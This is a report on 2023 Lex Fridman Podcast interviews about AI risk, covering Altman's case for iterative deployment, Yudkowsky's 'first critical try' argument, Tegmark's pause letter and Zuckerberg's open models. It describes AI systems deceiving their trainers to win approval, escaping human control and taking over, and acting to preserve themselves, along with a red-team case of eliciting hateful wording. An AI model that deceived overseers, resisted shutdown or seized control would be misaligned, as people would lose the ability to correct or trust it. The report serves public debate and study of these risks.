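# The Lex Fridman Podcast and the AI risk debate of 2023

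## The podcast, its host and its audience in early 2023

The Lex Fridman Podcast is an American interview show hosted by Lex Fridman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He usually talks to a single guest for two to four hours. The show began in 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast, and by 2023 its more popular episodes drew millions of views on YouTube. That year its guests came from nearly every side of the argument over whether advanced AI endangers humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared in March, followed within a week by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had just helped organise a call for a pause in AI development, appeared in April. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks the fear of AI is misplaced, were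 guests in June. Elon Musk, who had founded an AI company that year, appeared in November. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of a movement for faster technological progress, was the year's last guest.

The guests spoke to Fridman separately over nine months, and although their conversations look like a debate in hindsight, each guest was answering opponents who were not in the room.

### What the guests were arguing about

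OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its makers then adjust the model to give useful answers. Millions of people who had never thought about AI now had a system on their phones that could write an essay or fix code. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. Altman's episode came out eleven days later, after the open letter asking for a pause had been published.

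Four terms come up in all seven conversations. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each guest defines it a little differently, which may account for some of their disagreement about when it will arrive. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. People who worry about AGI often worry mainly about what comes after it, because a system that can do most intellectual work could presumably do AI research and so help build its own successor. People disagree about whether this would happen and how quickly.

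*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. A system that faithfully carries out the wishes of a malicious owner is aligned with its owner but badly misaligned with everyone else, so developers can solve alignment with a system's makers without making progress on alignment with humanity. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes outcomes that people survive, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow.

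The basic case for alarm is that AGI is coming, superintelligence may follow it, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and a misaligned one could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. A sceptic can dispute any of these claims. Superintelligence may be impossible or very far off, or alignment may turn out to be ordinary engineering that improves along with the product. One can also accept some of the danger and still hold that slowing down would do more harm, because it would delay AI's benefits or hand control of the technology to a few governments and companies.

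### How the show grew

Fridman was born in Soviet Tajikistan in 1983 and moved to the United States with his family when he was about eleven. He earned a doctorate at Drexel University in 2014, with a thesis on recognising computer users by their behaviour, and joined MIT the following year, where he studied how people drive partly automated cars. He had already hosted an interview show, *Take It Uneasy*, mostly with people from the judo world. According to *The Idiot*, a 2025 profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, he began the current podcast in April 2018.

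Tegmark was the first guest, and most of the others in the early run were also scientists and engineers. The show was then close to the research field. The guest list on the Lex Fridman Podcast site includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Juergen Schmidhuber, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. *Lexicap*, a collection of machine-made transcripts of the show, lists Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, as guest 17 and Elon Musk as guest 18.

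That episode came about through a 2019 MIT study of Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Musk's Tesla cars. The study, with Fridman as lead author, concluded that drivers stayed attentive while using Autopilot, which contradicted established research on how people behave around automated systems. It had not been peer reviewed, and Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road-safety regulator, called it "deeply flawed". It later disappeared from MIT's website. Musk liked the study and invited Fridman to Tesla for an interview. Their conversation was short and technical, but CJR credits it with taking Fridman's viewership from the thousands into the millions and giving him access to Silicon Valley. Critics have not forgotten that the show owed this access, at least at the start, to a finding that suited Musk.

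In 2020 Fridman replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the podcast's title with his own name. By then he was also interviewing historians, fighters, musicians and politicians. AI remained the subject he knew best, and since 2022 he has been a research scientist at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

### Format and reach

Each episode is one long conversation. Fridman asks broad questions, rarely interrupts, and often finishes by asking about the meaning of life. He mentions sponsors at the start or in the notes, so advertisements don't interrupt the conversation. He also likes to ask guests to *steelman* their opponents, or state the opposing view in its strongest form. That habit is probably the most useful part of the format for a subject like AI risk, where the camps seldom agree even on what the question is.

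The seven episodes were as follows.

| No. | Guest | Date (2023) | Length | YouTube views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 367 | Sam Altman | 25 March | 2 h 28 min | 6.65 million (July 2025) |
| 368 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 30 March | over 3 h | about 1.8 million (date of count unknown) |
| 371 | Max Tegmark | 13 April | 2 h 53 min | no reliable count |
| 383 | Mark Zuckerberg | 8 June | over 2 h 41 min | no reliable count |
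| 386 | Marc Andreessen | late June | over 3 h 13 min | no reliable count |
| 400 | Elon Musk | 9 November | over 2 h | about 10.5 million (date of count unknown) |
| 407 | Guillaume Verdon | 29 December | over 2 h | no reliable count |

The podcast feed gives exact audio lengths for Altman, *#367* (2023), and Tegmark, *#371* (2023), and the date for Zuckerberg, *#383* (2023). "Over" marks a minimum length, which for Zuckerberg and Andreessen is the time when the last chapter begins. Verdon's date follows from Fortune (2023), which on Saturday 30 December quoted him from "a Friday episode".

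The view counts are less reliable than the dates. The only precise one comes from a stored copy of the YouTube page for Fridman's *Sam Altman* (2023), which showed 6,652,756 views in July 2025. That total includes more than two years of later viewing, so it is a poor guide to how many people heard Altman in the spring of 2023. The figures for Yudkowsky and Musk come from third-party pages and are less precise. All of these counts exclude people who listened on Spotify, Apple Podcasts or another audio app, and there could be many of them for a three-hour conversation. The counts can also overstate the audience, because they include repeat views by the same person and views of only part of an episode.

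That last caveat matters more here than it would for a ten-minute video, because the discussion of danger often comes late. According to the chapter times in the Lex Fridman Podcast listing, "AI existential risk" comes two hours and 16 minutes into the Zuckerberg episode and lasts a little over six minutes, compared with 17 for the opening chapter on his jiu-jitsu competition. Andreessen's chapter on the dangers of AI lasts half an hour, but it begins after an hour and 38 minutes, much of it about web browsers and the early internet. Altman's 20 minutes on AI safety start at minute 23. Tegmark's episode is the one most plainly built around the subject. His chapters on the pause letter and on keeping control of AI run back to back for 54 minutes, beginning about half an hour in. Someone who listened to only the first hour of each episode would have heard a good deal of Tegmark's case but none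 of Andreessen's chapter on AI's dangers.

The channel was large and growing. It had 3.6 million subscribers in February 2024, according to the Boston Globe, and presumably fewer in early 2023. By July 2025 it had 4.69 million. CJR reported that by December 2025 Fridman's videos had close to a billion views and he had more subscribers than the Washington Post. It is much harder to say who these viewers were, and this report discusses the limited survey evidence on listeners alongside the episodes from the end of the year.

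Besides the seven, guests who talked about AI that year included the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, the computational biologist Manolis Kellis, Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, the programmers Chris Lattner and George Hotz, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. By the summer the subject came up in almost every interview. Fridman spent ten minutes on it with Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, and 13 with the actor Matthew McConaughey.

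### The dispute over the interviewing

By 2023, people openly disagreed about whether Fridman was a good interviewer. Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, published a long critique that January. He accepted that Fridman was sincere, was not an ideologue and tried to understand people on the left, but thought his neutral posture let falsehoods and ugly beliefs go unchallenged. He also counted far more guests from the right than from the left. In April, the day before the Tegmark episode came out, Julia Black wrote in Business Insider that the podcast had become a "safe space" for a technology elite hostile to "woke" politics. She quoted the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who said some scientists feared that Fridman was adding to a "cacophony of misinformation". In December, The Verge called him a "softball interviewer" in passing, in a news story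 about Jeff Bezos's space company.

The charge is that Fridman is too close to his guests and does not challenge what they say. The first part is fairly clear, at least for Musk. The November 2023 interview was their fourth, and in August Fridman had publicly thanked Musk as one of the friends with whom he had celebrated his birthday. CJR gives several examples of the second part, all from politics. Fridman nodded along when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the CIA was the world's biggest funder of journalism, and he stayed silent while Netanyahu defended Israeli settlements in the West Bank. When Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist in 2024, Fridman objected but then let the matter drop.

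Fridman can challenge a guest forcefully. The Forward's *In newly released interview with Kanye West* covered a conversation from October 2022 in which Fridman, who is Jewish, argued with the rapper over his attacks on Jews. West showed no remorse and at one point shouted that he did not trust Fridman. Robinson was still unimpressed, and held that an antisemite ought to leave such an interview angry.

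Fridman's defenders think his critics are asking for the wrong thing. In a Boston Globe profile of February 2024, the physicist Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate at MIT, said that Fridman helps people understand science and works at a higher intellectual level than many journalists on the same beat. In the same profile, Kellis praised him as a listener who comes to learn and has no agenda to push. They may be right, but they are hardly neutral, since both are Fridman's colleagues at MIT and had been guests on the show, Kellis repeatedly. The journalists are not entirely neutral either, because a show that gives powerful people friendly three-hour interviews takes interviews away from the press, as CJR openly says. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong who has less at stake, told CJR that the result is "glorified PR": guests show the side they want to show, their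 fame brings in listeners, and the listeners bring in more famous guests.

The political examples mostly involve statements that a prepared host could have checked, but much of what the seven guests in the AI episodes said about risk was forecast and argument. No fact-checker in 2023 could have determined whether superintelligence would be controllable. Listeners needed Fridman to press guests on how they knew what they claimed and what would change their minds, more than to correct them. Asking guests to steelman the opposing case helped only partly, because listeners then heard that case from someone who rejected it. Fridman's patience also gave a lot of latitude to guests with a financial interest in AI. Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk ran companies that were building it, Andreessen invested in such companies, and Verdon was founding one to make computer chips for it.

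Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine Jacobin and a past guest, gave CJR the best defence of the approach. He said that a long, open conversation reveals a person's worldview, and that listeners are sophisticated enough not to be convinced by whoever spoke last. On AI, that defence works best for people who heard several of the guests, because the strongest answer to Altman was in Yudkowsky's episode. Altman's episode has more than three times as many views as Yudkowsky's, which suggests that many people did not go on to watch the second, though the counts are rough and come from different dates.

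## March 2023: Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Altman and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can learn to align AI by releasing imperfect systems and correcting what goes wrong. Altman was running OpenAI on the assumption that they can. Yudkowsky thought the method would work until someone built a system capable of killing everyone, because a single failure would then leave no one alive to correct it.

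Fridman and Altman recorded their conversation on a Monday, six days after the release of GPT-4, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. That was 20 March, two days before the pause letter came out, so Altman was not replying to the letter. Fridman, who already planned to interview Yudkowsky, asked Altman about him by name, and Altman spent part of the conversation replying to Yudkowsky.

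### Altman's case for early release

Altman's example of alignment that works was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). After its initial training on text, a model contains a great deal of knowledge and can pass tests, he explained, but it is hard to use. OpenAI shows people two of the model's answers and asks which is better, then uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to make the model give more answers of the kind people prefer. Altman said this took remarkably little data. He thought ChatGPT succeeded more because of this step and its simple interface than because of the underlying model.

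Altman told Fridman that RLHF worked at the current scale, but that he did not think OpenAI had yet discovered a way to align a "super powerful system". He doubted that RLHF was mainly an alignment technique, since it also makes a better product. In his experience, better alignment methods tend to make models more capable, and vice versa. This helps a company recover the cost of safety work, but it makes progress on safety hard to tell apart from progress in general.

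Altman said OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and immediately gave it to "red teamers", people who try to make a system misbehave. The company also ran its own safety tests and worked on new ways to align the model. Altman called GPT-4 the most capable and most aligned model OpenAI had released, though far from perfect. He wanted the degree of alignment to increase faster than capability. This is a good rule if both can be measured, but he did not say how OpenAI measured either, and Fridman did not ask.

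Fridman raised an example from the system card, OpenAI's document on GPT-4's risks. A tester had asked the model for a way to say "I hate Jews" that Twitter would not take down. An early version suggested euphemisms. The released version wrote a sentence declaring strong dislike of a group of people "who follow Judaism", and Fridman was not sure whether that was a bad answer. Altman replied that when people talk about aligning AI with human values, they often mean the values they approve of. He wanted society to agree on broad limits, ideally through something like a constitutional convention, and users to choose for themselves within those limits. In the meantime, much depended on the people who rated the model's answers, and Altman said that selecting them was the part of the process OpenAI understood least.

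Altman's broader strategy was *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models early so that society and the company can learn from each. Users find abilities and faults that no internal team would think of, and OpenAI can fix the faults while the stakes are low. If something goes badly wrong, it can take the model offline. Altman also wanted to give governments and other institutions time to adapt. He said it would be frightening for the world to see nothing for years and then get a very powerful AGI all at once.

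The policy suits some futures better than others. Altman asked Fridman to imagine that the *takeoff*, the period of rapid improvement that might follow the first AGI, begins either next year or in 20 years, and lasts either one year or ten. Both men thought an early start and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Altman said that OpenAI tried to have the most impact in that kind of world, and that he was very afraid of fast takeoffs. He told Fridman that a slow takeoff is harder to get if AGI comes late, but didn't say why. OpenAI had explained in a blog post the month before that a longer wait lets more computing power accumulate for a sudden jump. A critic could answer that OpenAI's own releases were drawing in competitors and speeding up the whole field.

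When Fridman asked him to steelman the view that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape human control and kill everyone, Altman said that there was "some chance of that" and that people had to admit it or they would not work hard enough on the problem. Instead of making the case himself, he recommended a blog post by Yudkowsky that he found well reasoned, though he said that some of Yudkowsky's other work was hard to follow or had serious logical flaws. The post was probably *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which the notes to Yudkowsky's episode, #368, also link to. Later in the interview, Altman remarked that many people cannot even pretend to steelman the beliefs of someone they really disagree with.

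Altman answered Yudkowsky by saying that many predictions about AI had turned out wrong, including predictions about which safety problems would be hard. He said much of the founding work on AI safety dated from before people believed in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and had not been updated enough. The only way he knew to solve such a problem was to learn early, keep iterating and limit the number of "one-shot-to-get-it-right scenarios". In speaking only of limiting them, Altman allowed that a few might remain, and Yudkowsky's whole case is that at least one will.

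### The first critical try

Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on them. He had a devoted following online but reached a general audience only in 2023. In February he told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. On 29 March, the day before Fridman's episode came out, TIME published an article in which he called a six-month pause inadequate and demanded an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs. He wrote that governments should enforce the stop even if that meant destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. A Fox News reporter raised the article at a White House briefing on 30 March, and Marc Andreessen attacked the airstrike proposal on Fridman's show in June. Yudkowsky had thought governments very unlikely to agree,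 but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that friends had persuaded him people outside the technology industry might be more receptive. He also said it seemed undignified not to try.

Yudkowsky began his argument to Fridman with the history of AI. The researchers who founded the field in the 1950s hoped to make major progress in a summer, and were wrong by decades. That did no harm, because they could try again. With a system much smarter than its makers, he argued, the first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. He called this the "first critical try" in a TED talk that April, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Practice on weaker systems helps only if its lessons carry over, and he expected clever ideas that had worked on earlier models to fail once the AI was smarter than the people training it.

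He expects this because an RLHF trainer can reward only what the trainer can check. A model that tries to tell the truth and one that tries to win approval behave identically on questions whose answers the trainer knows. They get the same reward, so the training cannot favour the honest one. They behave differently on questions the trainer cannot judge, which are the ones that matter when a system knows more than people do. In the TED talk, Yudkowsky said that pressing thumbs up when things seem to go right does not produce a mind that wants nice things in situations unlike its training. OpenAI could release ten models and correct every visible fault in each without finding out whether they were trying to tell the truth or to win approval.

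Fridman suggested that weaker AI systems might help people solve alignment before stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky replied that this needs both a suggester, the AI, and a verifier, the people judging its proposals. If people cannot reliably tell the AI's good solutions from its bad ones, a stronger AI gets better at exploiting their mistakes.

Forum readers found this the weakest part of the interview. One pointed out that if you ask a system for the cube root of 148,877, you will approve only 53, because you can check the answer. The same reader imagined the Wright brothers getting an incomplete explanation of how wings produce lift. They would have approved it, built something, noticed that it didn't behave as predicted, and asked again. Another reader thought Yudkowsky contradicted himself, because he believes people could solve alignment themselves given enough time, which would require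 them to recognise a solution. The reply was that people working for decades have no adviser trying to fool them, and that an alignment proposal is much harder to check than a sum. I think the exchange supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky wanted, that nobody should simply trust a weak system's proposals. It does not follow that the proposals are useless, particularly if the system is too weak to deceive anyone systematically.

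### A fast mind among slow aliens

To convey what it would mean to face a much faster intelligence, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to put himself in the AI's place. Fridman was to imagine being a mind in a box, built by aliens who thought so slowly that they seemed to take an age to finish a sentence. In this scenario, the aliens did something he found abhorrent, such as factory farming, and he wanted their world to be different. He would have years to think for each decision they made. He could end up in charge without hating them, and they would have little chance to notice and respond.

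Fridman struggled with Yudkowsky's example about the aliens. He kept returning to whether he would want to harm them, while Yudkowsky wanted him to think about how the contest would go once his aims and theirs differed. Several forum readers found the exchange painful to listen to. One thought Yudkowsky should have offered Fridman some options to choose from, and another thought he should have dropped the example sooner.

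The thought experiment is a good argument that speed would decide a conflict between the two sides, but Yudkowsky assumes the conflict from the start. A newcomer to the forum, who knew Yudkowsky mainly through Fridman's podcast, noticed this and proposed a version in which the fast mind is in a box in a world of slow *humans*. AI systems learn from human writing, the newcomer reasoned, so perhaps they are closer to someone we raised than to an alien. Fridman had said something similar in the interview. Yudkowsky answered that a system trained to predict what people write need not be like a person inside, much as an actor can play a character without sharing the character's wishes. Other readers added that training can produce many different minds that perform equally well. These replies are reasons to be uncertain about what is inside the system, but they don't prove that it is hostile.

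### Being wrong, and being understood

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected stacking more layers of transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone beyond where he thought the approach would stop. He had also expected a clearer break, with some final discovery producing an obviously general intelligence. GPT-4 seemed to him to be on the threshold, which was "not quite how I expected it to play out". This admission helps Altman because iterative deployment depends on a gradual approach to AGI. Yudkowsky, however, took his mistake as a reason to worry that GPT-5 might be less ambiguous, and that it would be harder to turn back once businesses depended on it.

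Yudkowsky was firmly against open-sourcing GPT-4. He said open source has its place, but not for something powerful that its makers do not know how to control and would need time to learn to control. Altman and Fridman also opposed it, for different reasons. When Altman raised the question in his interview, Fridman said no because he knew people at OpenAI and they were good people. "What does knowing the people at OpenAI have to do with it?" Altman asked, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

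Fridman then asked Yudkowsky to steelman the case for openness. Yudkowsky refused, saying he did not believe in steelmanning. He preferred the "ideological Turing test", in which you describe an opponent's view so accurately that listeners cannot tell you from a real supporter. He wanted people to understand his actual argument, and a steelman replaces it with whatever the other person finds most reasonable. Fridman disagreed and saw steelmanning as a form of humility and empathy. Yudkowsky's standard is probably more useful to a listener because it can show whether a guest has understood the other side, and Altman's reading recommendation would not have met it.

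### What listeners and researchers made of it

Most of the forum readers quoted above already knew the arguments. One expected Fridman's audience to bring more newcomers than Bankless or TIME had. The readers liked the length and seriousness of the conversation, but complained that Fridman changed the subject whenever Yudkowsky neared an important point. They also thought that Yudkowsky assumed too much knowledge and never properly explained why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would seek resources and try to survive, and so come into conflict with people. After Yudkowsky's interview with Patel a week later, a reader of *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast* wished that Yudkowsky had spent the time on a complete paper with references.

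It is hard to say whether he persuaded people who were new to the subject. The few newcomers who wrote on the forum took the danger seriously enough to argue about it at length, but most were unconvinced on some central point. One asked why a program with no natural lifespan would be impatient with slow humans. However, people who join a forum to object are not a representative sample of such a large audience.

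Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, had already written one of the most detailed rebuttals, in response to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview. Yudkowsky often compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced creatures who like ice cream and use contraception. Pope argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the comparison fails because evolution never supervised what individual humans learned, whereas developers choose what they reward. He advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions. A reader of the post asked what happens if somebody does so on purpose. Yudkowsky's objection applies even to well-meaning trainers, who will sometimes reward a bad action by accident if they cannot recognise it.

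Pope also questioned whether new ideas in machine learning fail the first time. His example was the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other, which Ian Goodfellow got working on his first attempt. One commenter counted this as a point against Yudkowsky, but had heard that many people tried similar ideas before Goodfellow and failed. Researchers rarely publish failures, so the successes make the work look easier than it is. The same commenter thought Pope had misread Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about neural networks. Even if so, Yudkowsky had told Fridman that he had underestimated neural networks.

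Positions in the debate were more mixed than the two opposing interviews suggest. In the summer of 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for a discussion in which all three accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Aaronson recalled in *Will AI Destroy Us?* that he sometimes sided with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus.

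### Where they stand now

Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. It is a better organized version of the argument he made to Fridman. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that companies grow AIs with strange drives that nobody intended and make them smarter and smarter, and that the AIs then rearrange the world for their own purposes, killing people as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares also filled the gap that the forum readers had complained about. Soares said in StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* that an AI does not need a survival instinct, because it can work out that it has to survive to achieve anything else.

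The Guardian's reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, while the New York Times's compared it to a Scientology manual. Specialists were also divided. Readers discussing *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality*, an interview promoting the book, cited a tentatively supportive review by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, but one of them argued that current AIs had proved easier to align than people expected. Soares answers that nobody is close to giving an AI aims that would survive its growth into a superintelligence. The good behaviour of current models cannot refute this claim, which concerns systems that do not exist yet, but it should still count as some evidence against it. David Dalrymple, who led the Safeguarded AI research programme, has cut his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 5%. According to StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*,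 his main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether sufficiently intelligent minds tend to become wise.

Altman's position has moved more. In 2023 he told Fridman that OpenAI's nonprofit was fully in charge and that he did not want control of its board. That November the board fired him, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. When he returned to the podcast in March 2024, he accepted that the board's inability to fire him in practice was a governance failure. He still defended iterative deployment and thought OpenAI should perhaps release its models in even smaller steps. He said losing control of an AGI was not his top worry at the time, though it had worried him more in the past and might again.

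In September 2026 Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to slow AI development down. This is consistent with his 2023 interview, in which he told Fridman he wanted a slow takeoff. At the time he hoped to achieve one by starting early and releasing often. He now also supports holding the pace back, whereas Yudkowsky wants the work to stop.

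## April to June 2023: Tegmark, Zuckerberg and Andreessen

Altman and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about how dangerous AI is, and the next three guests turned to what to do about it. Tegmark wanted the leading labs to stop training larger models for at least six months. Zuckerberg wanted to give models away, and Andreessen wanted governments to leave developers alone.

### The pause letter

Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly.

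During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Labs could keep refining and selling the models they already had.

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell. Both signed it, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Nate Soares signed it. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than none, but he did not sign.

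Fridman told his listeners that more than 50,000 people had signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 27,565 signatures on 5 May, three weeks after the episode, and now lists 31,810. The gap may be names that FLI had not yet checked; pranksters had added false ones in the first days.

Some critics of the letter were worried about AI too. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others said it put a science-fiction scenario ahead of the harm AI was already doing. FLI replied that it cared about both. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a six-month pause might have had little effect on OpenAI and more on the companies trying to catch up with it.

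### Why labs might race against their own wishes

According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a summary of the episode, Tegmark considered the heads of the labs idealists caught in a race that none of them could leave on their own. A chief executive who slowed down would lose customers to a rival, and shareholders could replace them. Tegmark called this force Moloch, after the god in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that Fridman linked in the episode notes. In the essay, Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. Overfishing is one example, since each crew gains by catching more fish until none are left.

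A game with two labs makes the argument easier to check. The payoffs are illustrative and do not come from the episode. Each lab either pauses or races, and each cell gives Lab A's payoff first.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing, because racing wins it the whole market. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Lab A does better by racing in either case, and so does Lab B. They therefore both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

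Suppose that racing brings a penalty, such as a fine or public disgrace, that lowers a lab's score by 2 points. A lab that races then scores 2 if the other lab pauses and −1 if it also races, so pausing is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect. Tegmark hoped the letter would supply some of this pressure, which would fall on all the labs at once and give their leaders an excuse to offer shareholders for pausing.

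Tegmark also told Fridman that this was a suicide race rather than an arms race, because whoever built an uncontrollable AI first would lose along with everyone else. This would lower the payoff for racing alone, say from 4 to 2, because the winner will probably lose control of what it has built. Lab A should then pause if it expects Lab B to pause (3 against 2) and race if it expects Lab B to race (1 against 0). With these payoffs, it should pause whenever it thinks Lab B is more likely to pause than to race. No penalty is needed, but each lab must be able to see that the other has really stopped.

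So a lot depends on what lab leaders believe. Trust and inspection might be enough to stop them if they think the danger is large, but only pressure will if they think it is small. Altman doesn't fit neatly into either group, because he was releasing models early partly because he believed it was right. His support in 2026 for slowing down is better evidence that lab leaders would accept a slower pace if their rivals did too.

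Fridman raised with Tegmark the idea of releasing AI systems early, as Altman advocated, and halting once they began to look dangerous. Tegmark doubted that anyone would halt. In a transcript of part of the episode, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he lists things that safety researchers had long warned against, including teaching an AI to write code, which could help it improve itself, and connecting it to the internet. Russell had argued against letting AI learn to manipulate people, which Tegmark thought social media algorithms already did. Developers had gone ahead each time. His list is a good reason to doubt a plan that relies on companies to notice a warning sign and stop, though it doesn't show that Altman was wrong about the value of learning from weak systems.

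Tegmark was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what people could do with extra time. He pointed out that a mathematical proof is much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI might therefore write software together with a proof that the software is safe, and a simple program that people trust could check the proof. Because the checker does not have to be smart, this partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that people cannot judge a smarter system's proposals. Somebody still has to define "safe" in mathematical terms, and that may be the harder part.

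### China, enforcement and six months

Tegmark answered the objection about China by arguing that the Chinese government fears losing control too. He reminded Fridman that it had jailed the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies. Albergotti (2023) pressed him on China again that September, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. Tegmark replied that China had restrained its technology companies more than America had, and that the Communist Party was terrified that a company would build a superintelligence and overthrow the Party. He said each government should first restrain its own companies, out of self-interest, and then negotiate with the others as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear weapons.

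This is plausible, but a government that fears its own companies may still want a superintelligence that it controls. Tegmark's argument persuades such a government only if it also believes that nobody could control one.

Fortune (2023) noted that the letter demanded a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. FLI soon gave a partial answer in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, which is a reasonable guide to a model's power. Tegmark added in September that few companies make the necessary chips, and that the largest data centres use so much power that they are visible from space. Chip sellers could have to identify their big customers, much as banks do. He also wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines,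 so that companies would have to demonstrate safety before selling a system.

Albergotti then asked whether smaller, more efficient models were encouraging. Tegmark found them frightening and compared them to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, he said, so people would eventually learn to build powerful AI with far less hardware. This is a serious problem for his own proposal, because controls on chips and data centres could work for some years but would become less effective as the software improved.

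FLI said in its FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it also admitted that the governance measures in the letter would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to put them in place would give rivals more time to catch up. FLI's precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The biologists were a fairly small community, though, and did not yet have an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars behind them.

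### What happened to the pause

No lab paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss a pause and had never expected an immediate one, although the letter asked labs to pause "immediately".

The letter has a better claim to have changed the conversation. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. Aguirre later added President Biden's executive order on AI and the first international AI safety summit, where 28 countries signed a declaration. But FLI is not a neutral judge of its own influence. The EU had proposed its law in 2021, and ChatGPT would have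 drawn politicians' attention anyway. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes much further than the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute lists 134,015 signatories, over four times as many as for the pause letter. Tegmark also now appeals to legislators rather than the labs. In February 2026, after an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that people's safety and rights must not depend on a company's internal policy.

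### Zuckerberg and open models

Tegmark thought the most advanced models were already too dangerous to release openly. Zuckerberg, who appeared on 8 June, was about to choose open release. In February Meta had offered its language model LLaMA to researchers, and within days someone leaked the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it. A model whose makers publish its weights is called an *open-weight model*, though Zuckerberg and the other guests usually said "open source".

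Meta was divided over what to do with the next version. According to Fortune (2024), scientists and US senators had rebuked the company for two earlier open releases, and Zuckerberg consulted people on every side before making the decision himself. Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July, less than six weeks after the episode.

Fridman and Zuckerberg spent about 25 minutes on open source and Meta's next model, according to the chapter times in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Summify's *Mark Zuckerberg* summarizes his case for openness, which is that it lets more people build things and makes models safer because outsiders can examine them. He also expected there to be many AIs, made for particular people and businesses, rather than one that everybody used.

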